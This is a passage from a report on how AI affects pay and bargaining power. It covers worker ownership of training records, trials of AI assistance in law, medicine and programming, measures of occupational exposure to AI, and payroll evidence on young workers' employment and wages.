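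In the model, a worker who refuses to sell her records also loses her job. Letting workers sell their records separately from their labor would not solve the problem. With the weaker tool, Ben's records alone would let the firm cut each worker's salary by 40, so it could offer him 60 for them. Ben would gain 20 after the pay cut, and Ana would lose 40. If Ana expects Ben to sell, she may as well sell first, at almost any price.

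When there are only two workers, higher pay in the first year partly offsets the later loss. The firm is willing to pay for a second set of records because it gives the firm an advantage in later negotiations. If both years count equally, each lawyer would earn 70 in the first year and 10 in the second, compared with 50 in each year without the tool. With three or more interchangeable workers, one extra set of records adds nothing, so first-year pay stays at 50.

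Individual ownership works better when workers' knowledge differs. If Ana's and Ben's records each contributed a separate 40 to the weaker tool, the firm would still have a tool that produces 40 if either withdrew. Each would earn 30, less than under joint ownership but three times what they earn when the firm owns the records. A surgeon with a rare technique might reasonably want to sell her own data, but a junior accountant probably has thousands of substitutes.

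Joint ownership also has difficulties. The model treats the workers as a single union that also bargains over wages, and it leaves out disagreements among them. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the best workers' records may be worth much more than others', which could make the proceeds hard to divide. The group would also have to include enough of the people who know the same things. If Ana and Ben bargain together but a third lawyer at the firm sells the same knowledge, their threat to withdraw gives them little leverage.

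Both kinds of ownership also depend on being able to withdraw the data. Ekelhart and colleagues propose that systems record who contributed each piece of knowledge when it is stored, and that firms set up a procedure for separating a worker's contributions when they leave. Their paper is about system design and has no new data, but it reveals a practical problem for the economic model. If a firm can't remove Ana's knowledge from a trained model, her right to withdraw it gives her no bargaining power in the second year. She would have to negotiate before training starts, as some unions have begun to do.

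The law mostly does not provide for either arrangement. *Data Rights for Workers* (Kim and Leavitt, 2026) observes that nearly all recent data-protection laws and proposals exclude workers. It argues that extending these laws to workers would protect them little, because the laws treat data as a matter between a company and an individual consumer. The Hamilton Project, a US economic policy group, wants to discourage "expertise theft" through legal frameworks that support workers' ownership of their capabilities. In the two-lawyer example, such a framework would protect pay only if it let the lawyers refuse together.

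### Asking professionals to build AI assistants

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment, run in June and July 2026, that captured professional judgement more closely than survey answers do. The 61 participants were professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing. Each spent about an hour on a simulated task from their own field, such as negotiating with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than the participant had authority to offer. They explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated colleagues. A language model then turned all this into a reusable set of instructions.

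The researchers asked half of the participants whether other professionals could reuse the material, and the other half whether AI systems could. Thirty of 31 people agreed to human reuse, compared with 23 of 30 for AI. The gap is statistically significant, but its true size is very uncertain because only seven people refused AI reuse and one refused human reuse. A follow-up question about contributing to an actual repository gave broadly similar results.

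People in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence that came with their expertise than people in the human group did (4.1 versus 3.1 on a seven-point scale). Five of them mentioned that they might be replaced, compared with one person in the human group. They said they would be more willing to share if they got credit, or if they could correct and withdraw their material later. But some wanted to stay anonymous, which would make it harder to reward them.

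Participants in the simulation were free to refuse and had no career at stake, whereas an employer may collect the same material automatically. Song and colleagues think people might be more reluctant at work than in a paid study, but reluctance has little effect on pay if workers can't act on it.

*Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026), a field experiment registered in July 2026, could show what professionals do when their own careers are involved. A large consulting firm planned to invite about 5,000 employees in roughly 300 teams to create AI agents trained on their own knowledge. It would offer half of the teams recognition, help with promotion and intellectual property they could take with them if they left. It would also tell some employees that it might combine similar agents and share any credit between their creators, and tell others that their agents would compete.

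The registration contains no results. If the offer persuades more people to take part, it will be hard to tell why, because the offer combines several rewards that affect bargaining differently. Promotion depends on staying at the firm, whereas intellectual property that a consultant can take to a competitor improves her outside option. The comparison between combined and competing agents is closer to Ana and Ben's problem, although the firm decides whether to combine the agents and the consultants do not bargain as a group.

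### The missing evidence on pay

The consulting experiment mainly measures whether employees sign up and how much effort they put in. None of the studies described here tracks the pay of workers whose records trained a tool. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument and the two-lawyer example both predict that these workers will lose bargaining power, but they can't show how much they lose in practice, or whether employers use the advantage this gives them.

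There is some evidence that the knowledge firms build up with AI is valuable to them. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) trace productivity gains from AI investment to durable, firm-specific knowledge, which they measure using workers' job descriptions, and link the gains to jobs that require AI skills. This does not show that a firm profited from recording its experts, and the people in those jobs may have been well paid for what they built.

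To measure the effect on pay, researchers would need to know whose records a firm used to train the tool and what those people earned before and after. They would also have to follow the ones who left, since an expert whose employer no longer needs her may still get a good offer from a firm without the tool. Comparing her with an equally good colleague whose work the firm never recorded would help, but his pay could fall too if the tool can do what he does.

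## Trials and staged rollouts: what AI does to differences in performance

The call centre whose AI assistant learned from its best agents gave staff the tool at different times. A staged rollout like this lets researchers compare people who have a tool with colleagues who don't. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) made this comparison in *Generative AI at Work*, using data on 5,172 agents. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more customer issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

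Althoff and Reichardt cite this result and three similar ones as their reason for modelling simplification, and in their model AI narrows wage differences. But some studies find that AI widens differences in performance, and even when it narrows them, differences in pay may not narrow.

### Early experiments with ChatGPT and GPT-4

Noy and Zhang (2023) gave ChatGPT to some of the 444 college-educated professionals in an online writing experiment. According to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), quality rose by 0.45 standard deviations and the time taken fell by 0.83 standard deviations. People who did worse without the tool gained most.

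In June 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group took part in an experiment with GPT-4, then the most capable model. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of them worked on 18 product-development tasks that suited the model. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers than those without it. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an initial test improved by about 43%, compared with 17% for those in the upper half.

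The other consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, 84% reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts. Yet the AI-assisted answers scored higher for coherence, so a manager who judged the consultants by how well their reports read might have rewarded people whose answers were wrong.

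### Differences between education groups

Firms tend to hire people with similar education for similar jobs, so a trial inside one firm shows little about the gap between graduates and everyone else. In late 2025, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished secondary school but had completed less than half of any later degree. Each participant read an email from a fictional boss, studied several documents and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. The researchers gave 562 randomly chosen participants an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

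| Average score, in standard deviations | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 |

The AI assistant closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between less and more educated people, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it. An employer might therefore hire a less educated person for such a job at lower pay, but an employer that gives everyone the tool would be comparing 1.24 for less educated people with 1.38 for more educated people.

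Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they had not simply copied its answers. They still scored 0.20 standard deviations below the more educated group.

These averages combine people who used the tool differently. Some asked the assistant for help with most of the task and spent little time on it, while others asked for as much help but spent longer. Both groups scored about equally on the main task. In the follow-up, the people who had spent longer scored 0.73 standard deviations above those who had used little help and little time, while the people who had hurried scored 0.07 above them. Participants chose how to work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial. But it suggests that an employer who sees only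 finished work can't tell who would cope when the tool fails.

### Law

Newer legal tools have improved the quality of work more than GPT-4 did. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where it did help, the least skilled students improved most.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two later tools, o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), a University of Michigan magazine, the 127 students each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. They did two without AI and two with each tool. Both tools improved quality, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

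In a later experiment, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, Schwarcz and three other Minnesota professors had about 100 law students work through a case in stages. Students who used AI to compile the legal materials did that work 50% to 70% better than the rest. They also did better at the next stage, when nobody had AI. At the end, everyone used AI to revise a memo. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Part of the narrowing in performance therefore came from damage to good work, which the size of the gap alone would not show.

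### Medicine

Doctors have gained less from AI than law students. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to diagnose written cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why doctors with GPT-4 did so much worse than GPT-4 alone, though they may have dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

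The 92% may matter more than the 76% to a doctor negotiating her salary, because it roughly indicates how well a hospital could manage without her judgement, and so how strong its fallback is. Most trials of assisted work don't measure this. The figure is only a rough guide because someone had already examined the patients and written up the cases.

Another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes to each case. A doctor paid per patient would lose money by using it unless better decisions earned a higher fee.

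A trial in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics between April and July 2025 covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients without being doctors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had AI and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham, whose researchers ran the trial, says in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that the tool did improve notes and recommendations. If the clinics' income had depended on how patients fared, the tool would have brought in no extra money to share with staff.

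In stroke care, an AI tool narrowed the gap between specialists and non-specialists. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) reports that junior specialists chose the right treatment 67% of the time without AI and 83% with it. Non-specialists improved from 60% to 85%, slightly above the junior specialists who also used it. Expert specialists showed no clear gain, probably because they had little room to improve.

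### Programming, from autocomplete to agents

Programmers have tested more generations of AI tools than any other profession. Early tools suggested the next few lines as a person typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues, 2026) combined randomised trials of such a tool among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those using it completed an estimated 26% more tasks, though the plausible range is wide, from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

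Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each of 246 tasks was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards the developers believed it had cut their completion time by 20%. A programmer who asks for a raise based on her own estimate of how much time AI saves could therefore be badly wrong.

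That finding is now out of date. METR, the research organisation behind the study, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, but either figure could be due to chance. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks with most to gain, so it probably understates the differences between developers too.

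Even in this sample, AI's effect varied. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated an average speedup of 6%, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially and 25% for the developer who gained most.

Observational data provide more evidence on agents, which write and edit code over many steps. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched AI users among more than 100,000 developers with similar developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete alone raised the number of saved code changes by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer took the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone took it to 180%. Less active developers gained more.

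Sarkar's study of an agent in the code editor Cursor suggests that experience also helps developers use AI. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that organisations with access to the agent merged 39% more code each week than those without it. Each additional 6.6 years of experience went with a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's code, whereas with autocomplete, less experienced workers accepted more. Experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent to plan or explain something before writing code, according to LeadDev. Cruces and colleagues cite research by Daniotti and colleagues on more than 160,000 developers, in which the gains went mainly to experienced developers.

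These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a senior engineer who spends her days reviewing other people's work may count as "less active", and a developer can accept more code without producing more. Together, though, they are a good reason not to assume that agents will help beginners most just because autocomplete did.

### Why AI narrows some gaps and widens others

AI's effect on the performance gap between workers depends much on how often the tool is right and whether the worker can tell when it is wrong. In a hypothetical example, a weaker worker solves 60% of cases alone and a stronger one solves 90%. The weaker worker accepts every answer the tool gives. The stronger worker may do the same, or spot each wrong answer and try the case herself, succeeding 90% of the time.

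| | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| Tool is right 80% of the time, both accept everything | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Tool is right 80% of the time, stronger worker corrects it | 80% | 98% | 18 |
| Tool is right 50% of the time, stronger worker corrects it | 50% | 95% | 45 |

When both workers accept all of the tool's output, the gap between them disappears, partly because the stronger worker gets worse, as some of the best law students did. When the stronger worker corrects the tool, the gap narrows only if the tool is right more than two-thirds of the time. A trial with the same workers and software can therefore produce the opposite result on a harder task.

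As a tool improves, it could also first widen the original gap and later narrow it, as happens in this example when accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. Cruces and colleagues note that in a model by Benzell and Myers, inequality can also rise and fall as AI improves.

Working with agents requires another skill, which is deciding what to ask for and how to divide up the work. In the Argentine trial, more educated people wrote more detailed instructions and organised their conversations with the assistant better, which helps explain why they still performed slightly better. That task took about ten minutes. Directing an agent through a week's work leaves more room for such differences, which is one reason results from chatbots may not apply to agents.

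Cruces and colleagues also describe a trial in which Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant that offered business advice. On average, the assistant had no significant effect on revenue or profit. But the gap between entrepreneurs widened, because those who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost, much like the workers in the last row of the table. This trial comes closer than the others to measuring AI's effect on earnings, because profit is close to pay for people who run their own business.

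### From a performance gap to a pay gap

Employees' pay depends on the rule their employer uses. Suppose Maya completes 10 cases an hour and Tom completes 6. A tool brings Tom up to 8 and does nothing for Maya. Before the tool, she earns $50 an hour and he earns $30, for one of three reasons:

- They earn a piece rate of $5 a case.
- They have fixed salaries that reflect their past performance.
- They each earn $30, and whoever completes more cases gets a $20 bonus.

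| | Maya's hourly pay | Tom's hourly pay | Pay gap | Employer's pay cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | $50 | $30 | $20 | $5.00 |
| After, with a piece rate | $50 | $40 | $10 | $5.00 |
| After, with fixed salaries | $50 | $30 | $20 | $4.44 |
| After, with a bonus for rank | $50 | $30 | $20 | $4.44 |

The performance gap halves under every pay scheme, but the pay gap halves only under the piece rate. With fixed salaries or a bonus for rank, the employer keeps the gain. Pay in Althoff and Reichardt's model works much like a piece rate, because competition makes each worker's wage equal the value of what she produces minus the cost of machines.

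Tom could ask for a higher salary, but if the firm owns the tool, his outside option has not improved. At an employer without it, he would go back to 6 cases an hour.

The pay gap could still narrow over time under the bonus if output varies from week to week. If Tom now beats Maya in three weeks out of ten, he averages $36 an hour and she averages $44. If the tool lifted his output just above hers, he would take the whole bonus, and a tiny difference in performance would reverse a $20 difference in pay.

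Many professional firms reward higher-ranked performers with promotion. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that promotion at Boston Consulting Group depends largely on strict performance appraisals, and that some versions of the tasks in their trial resemble tests the firm uses to choose recruits. If AI makes consultants' work look more alike, the firm may have to base promotion on something else, such as how people deal with clients. The trial did not track promotions or salaries.

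Two other trials show how a pay rule can separate pay from performance. Cruces and colleagues ranked each person within a group that had the same level of education and the same access to AI. The top third of each group received 25,000 pesos (about $18), the middle third half of that and the bottom third nothing. They did this partly for fairness, but it prevented AI from changing any group's average bonus, however much it raised scores.

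METR paid developers by the hour. At its rate of $50, a task that takes ten hours without AI earns a developer $500. If AI cuts the time by 18%, the same task earns $410, and she has to find more work to earn as much as before. Even so, some developers declined the paid work because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. They may value the tool enough to give up some pay for it, although METR had also cut its rate from $150, which probably discouraged people from taking part.

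### When the extra output is worth little

A piece rate rewards Tom because someone wants the two extra cases he completes each hour. Extra code is not always as valuable. Demirer and colleagues found that the full set of AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but finished releases by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of them did not rise.

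They attribute this to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review code before a project can use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a 2026 study of one company's developers over 28 months, describes the problem in its title. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage, so one is a poor replacement for the other.

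A simplified version of their model shows what this could do to pay. Let a project's output depend equally on code and on hours of review, with both starting at 1:

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × review^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimate of 0.25. If the amount of code doubles and review stays the same, output rises by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If competition sets pay and the price of software doesn't change, doubling the code more than doubles total pay for reviewing and cuts total pay for writing code by 73%.

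If reviewing code has become the scarce skill, a junior programmer could catch up with her seniors at writing code and still fall further behind in pay. The estimate is based on tools available up to early 2026, and agents that reviewed code reliably would make that skill less scarce.

### Prices, contracts and hiring

Trials compare people who face the same prices and work under existing contracts. If every firm gave its staff the tool that helps Tom, the extra cases would push down what clients pay. Suppose the piece rate fell from $5 to $4.44. Maya would earn $44 an hour and Tom $36, so the gap would narrow partly because Maya's pay fell. Her output would be unchanged, and a trial at one firm would have shown no effect of the tool on her.

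Contracts also take longer to change than most trials last. In August 2024, 647 customer-service workers at the Chinese company Alibaba took part in a 17-day experiment. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that 302 of them supervised an AI agent on suitable chats and handled the rest themselves, while the others handled every chat. Alibaba gave the agent to everyone the day after the experiment ended, so no group without it remained for comparing any later change in pay.

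Hiring can even reverse the effect on inequality. Suppose the firm now hires Priya, who would complete 2 cases an hour without the tool and completes 5 with it. The tool has narrowed the difference between any two of these three people. But before it arrived, the firm employed only Maya and Tom, who were 4 cases an hour apart, and now its best and worst performers are 5 apart. At $5 a case, the gap between the firm's highest and lowest earners would grow from $20 to $25 an hour.

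## Pay and employment in occupations exposed to AI

Payroll records and government surveys cover hiring and pay decisions that most trials are too short to capture. Researchers group occupations by their exposure to AI and compare how jobs and pay changed in each group after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their results depend partly on how they measure exposure.

### Rating what AI could do

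Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the ratings that many later studies use. They took 19,265 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each one takes without lowering its quality. There were three possible ratings:

- not exposed, if a language model could not save that much time;
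- directly exposed, if a chatbot could do so by itself;
- exposed with extra software, if someone would first have to build a tool around the model.

The usual measure of an occupation's exposure to AI, called beta, is the share of its tasks that are directly exposed plus half the share that are exposed only with extra software. If two of a lawyer's ten equally important tasks are directly exposed and four are exposed only with extra software, her occupation scores 0.4. By this measure, about 19% of American workers were in occupations where at least half the tasks were exposed.

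GPT-4 and human raters both applied the rules and agreed about two-thirds of the time. The human raters knew language models well but were often unfamiliar with the jobs.

Eloundou and colleagues did not try to separate tools that help workers from tools that replace them. A task gets the same rating whether AI would lead the worker to do twice as much of it or the firm to employ half as many people. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that beta also doesn't measure whether people are using AI.

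The ratings also go out of date. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Yin and colleagues had three newer models apply the same rules, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) recommends repeating the ratings regularly for this reason. A general rise in scores would do little harm to studies that only rank occupations, but a change in the ranking would. Yin and colleagues found that the ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

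### What people ask Claude to do

The Anthropic Economic Index uses records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude matches each conversation to a task in the government database and classifies it as automating or augmenting. A conversation is automating if the user hands over a whole task or keeps pasting in error messages until the result works. It is augmenting if the user refines something together with Claude, asks it to check their work or wants to learn about a subject.

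*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) reports that 57% of conversations in the first release were augmenting and 43% automating. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that when businesses built Claude into their own software, 77% of their exchanges were automating and 12% augmenting.

The labels "automating" and "augmenting" describe how a person and Claude divide the work within a conversation, which can be a poor guide to demand for labour. Suppose a lawyer asks Claude for a complete contract and then spends an hour correcting it in a word processor. The conversation counts as automating, although Claude assisted her. If her client asks Claude to teach him to write the contract himself, the conversation counts as augmenting, even though the lawyer loses the work. The labels also don't reflect how much new business lower prices would bring in.

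### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees under 70. Large firms and exposed occupations make up a larger share of the sample than of the US economy.

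The August 2026 version of the study finds no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4%.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10% over the whole period.

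The shortfall arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. The people most affected may be missing from the data, because graduates who were never hired don't appear in payroll records.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic labels to compare kinds of AI use, calling augmenting use "complementary". The table shows how much employment growth differed in occupations with one standard deviation more of each kind of use, controlling for the other kind and for overall Claude use. The later data combine three releases of the index from September 2025 to April 2026.

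| Age | Automating use, March 2025 data | Complementary use, March 2025 data | Automating use, later data | Complementary use, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% | −8.4% | −1.0% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% | −4.1% | −0.2% |
| 31–34 | −1.7% | +1.4% | −1.8% | −0.1% |
| 35–40 | −1.4% | +0.4% | −1.8% | −1.2% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% | −0.8% | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% | −0.4% | +1.4% |

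Using AI to automate work predicts a large decline in employment for the youngest workers and a smaller one for those in their late twenties. Using it to complement workers is associated with small employment gains for those over 40, although in the March 2025 data the gain for those aged 50 and over is only marginally significant. In the same data, employment growth for workers aged 50 and over was 3.7% lower in occupations where people used Claude more overall, a difference larger than the gain associated with complementary use.

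One explanation is that AI can replace the codified knowledge that graduates bring from university more easily than the tacit knowledge of experienced staff. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this pattern is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and this pattern holds after the same adjustment.

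The automating label may also partly be a proxy for programming, since nearly all the conversations in which users kept pasting in error messages were about code. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the shortfall for young workers when they leave out computer occupations, but they report that check for exposure in general, not for the figures in the table.

### Base pay has hardly diverged

In ADP's records, base pay after inflation grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations, for both young and older workers. The records show little sign of the lower salaries that one might expect, along with fewer jobs, if employers needed young workers less.

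Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at pay for people who stayed with one employer and people who had just joined one. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations at all ages. Among young recruits, starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure, while among older recruits it rose slightly faster in exposed occupations. These differences are all small compared with the gap in employment.

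Employers may be slow to change salaries. The study also suggests that the opposite effects of losing easy and hard tasks, as in the expertise model, may cancel out across occupations.

Average pay can also hide a pay cut if firms hire more selectively. Suppose a firm used to hire ten graduates a year, five at $60,000 and five stronger ones at $80,000, for an average of $70,000. It now hires only the five stronger graduates, at $72,000 each. Average starting pay has risen by about 3%, but these recruits earn 10% less than similar recruits did before. The firm no longer hires the other five.

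The records also leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed occupations. If a bank cut its analysts' bonuses and left their salaries alone, the records would show no change in pay.

The data also don't measure what workers produce. If AI has made experienced staff in exposed occupations more productive and their total pay has grown no faster than other people's, the markdown has widened and someone other than the worker has received the gain. Flat base pay is consistent with that, but equally with AI having had little effect on output so far. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, using different data, find falling wages.

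### Interest rates, remote work and other explanations

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage firms from expanding, so they could have reduced entry-level hiring even without AI. Economists including Iscenko and Curto Millet have raised this objection.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations are generally less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Among firms they could follow from 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Allowing for sensitivity to interest rates changes this to 17.8 points, though their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it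 may miss some of the effect on office work. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for the link between AI exposure and employment. Many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI, and beginners may learn less when their colleagues are at home, which would make them less attractive to hire. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that the link became much weaker once they accounted for remote work.

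In the payroll data, the same adjustment reduces the gap only from about 18 points to 15. A gap also appears among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, exposure still predicted a smaller share of junior workers among new recruits. They conclude that the disagreement comes from the data. For instance, they identified junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role. The dispute remains unsettled, and the two causes may be connected, since firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

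Employment in exposed occupations was also changing before ChatGPT. It grew unusually fast early in the pandemic, rising about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, so the other 17 or so need another explanation.

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the most difference, reducing the gap from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. The effect of the education adjustment may mean that something else was hurting graduates, such as disruption to their education during the pandemic. It could also mean that the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, because AI is good at supplying the knowledge that universities teach.

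In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment declined overall, and the differences between more and less exposed occupations were small. Most professions are in this group. In fields such as law and financial analysis, the study is therefore stronger evidence of a decline in entry-level jobs than of AI causing that decline.

Other comparisons give the AI explanation some support. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most, although those states could differ in other ways. In professional, information and financial services, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations between 2022 and 2024 was similar in the payroll data (23 points) and a large government survey (21 points).

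Across all industries, however, the survey's gap was 2 points, compared with 13 in the payrolls, so the 19% shortfall should not be applied to the whole economy. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary published with the August version, adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up. Earlier versions of the study used such estimates for their headline figure. The three economists describe their results as patterns that AI may have helped to cause, not as estimates of its effect.

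### Two weaker estimates of the effect on pay

In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, a study published by the think tank Equitable Growth, Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) combined data on Claude conversations with American pay in 2024. Hourly pay in an occupation was 2.5% higher for each 1% more use that Anthropic labels augmenting, and 2.3% lower for each 1% more use it labels automating. Both figures allow for differences in workers' characteristics and the content of their jobs.

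Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* presents these as effects of AI on wages, but the study compares occupations at a single point in time. Software developers earned $72 an hour on average and use Claude more for augmentation than for automation, but they were well paid long before ChatGPT. The study would have needed to track their pay over time to show that AI changed it. The wages are also from 2024, before Anthropic published the usage data in early 2025.

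The size of the estimates is another reason for doubt. Taken literally, they imply that doubling an occupation's augmenting use would multiply its pay by 5.7, and doubling its automating use would cut its pay by 80%. Occupations with a lot of one kind of use usually have a lot of the other, so the estimates depend on small differences between the two. The index also records the task rather than the user's job. College teaching accounts for 20% of the conversations in this study, and many of those were presumably with students.

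In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok, economists at the asset manager Apollo Global Management, compared pay before and after ChatGPT. They estimate that after 2023, wages in the occupations where people use Claude most were 6.7% lower than if they had moved in line with wages in other occupations. They found no clear effect on employment. This highly exposed group contains only 11 occupations, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026).

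The estimate has limited relevance to skilled professionals. The loss was largest among service workers, at 24.3%, though that figure comes from a small sample and Edlich and Slok advise treating it with caution. For managers and professionals, the loss was about 4% and only marginally significant. The highest-paid quarter of occupations showed no clear effect.

### What a degree and a year of experience are worth

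Average pay in an occupation can stay the same while AI changes who earns more within it. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) looked for such changes in 655,919 responses given to a US government survey between January 2018 and June 2026.

They reasoned that schooling mainly provides codified knowledge, which AI now supplies cheaply, so an extra year of it should raise pay by less than before. Experience provides judgement, which should become more valuable when facts are easy to obtain. People learn fastest at the start of a career, so early experience should gain the most value. But long experience also includes routines that AI has made obsolete.

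The study's exposure index dates from 2021 and matches ten uses of AI to 52 abilities that jobs require. The study compared the most exposed quarter of occupations, which includes lawyers, software developers and financial managers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes waiters, truck drivers and construction labourers. It measured pay differences between people in the same occupation, such as a lawyer with three years of experience and one with four. A change that raised or lowered every lawyer's pay by the same percentage would not affect this measure.

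In the exposed occupations, each extra year of schooling went with about 7.5% higher pay before ChatGPT and 6.9% afterwards. In the least exposed occupations, the figure stayed at 1.7%. The value of an extra year of experience changed by different amounts over a career:

- for someone with three years of experience, it rose by 0.26 percentage points;
- at 15 years, there was no clear change;
- at 25 years, it fell by 0.12 percentage points.

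Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe this as a shift in favour of less experienced workers. But pay that rises faster early in a career can also mean that people start from a lower level, and their own estimates imply that this happened. They calculate that someone in an exposed occupation with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience earned about 3% less than they would have if the exposed occupations had followed the same path as the others. Combining this figure with the changes in the value of schooling and experience gives rough results for other workers:

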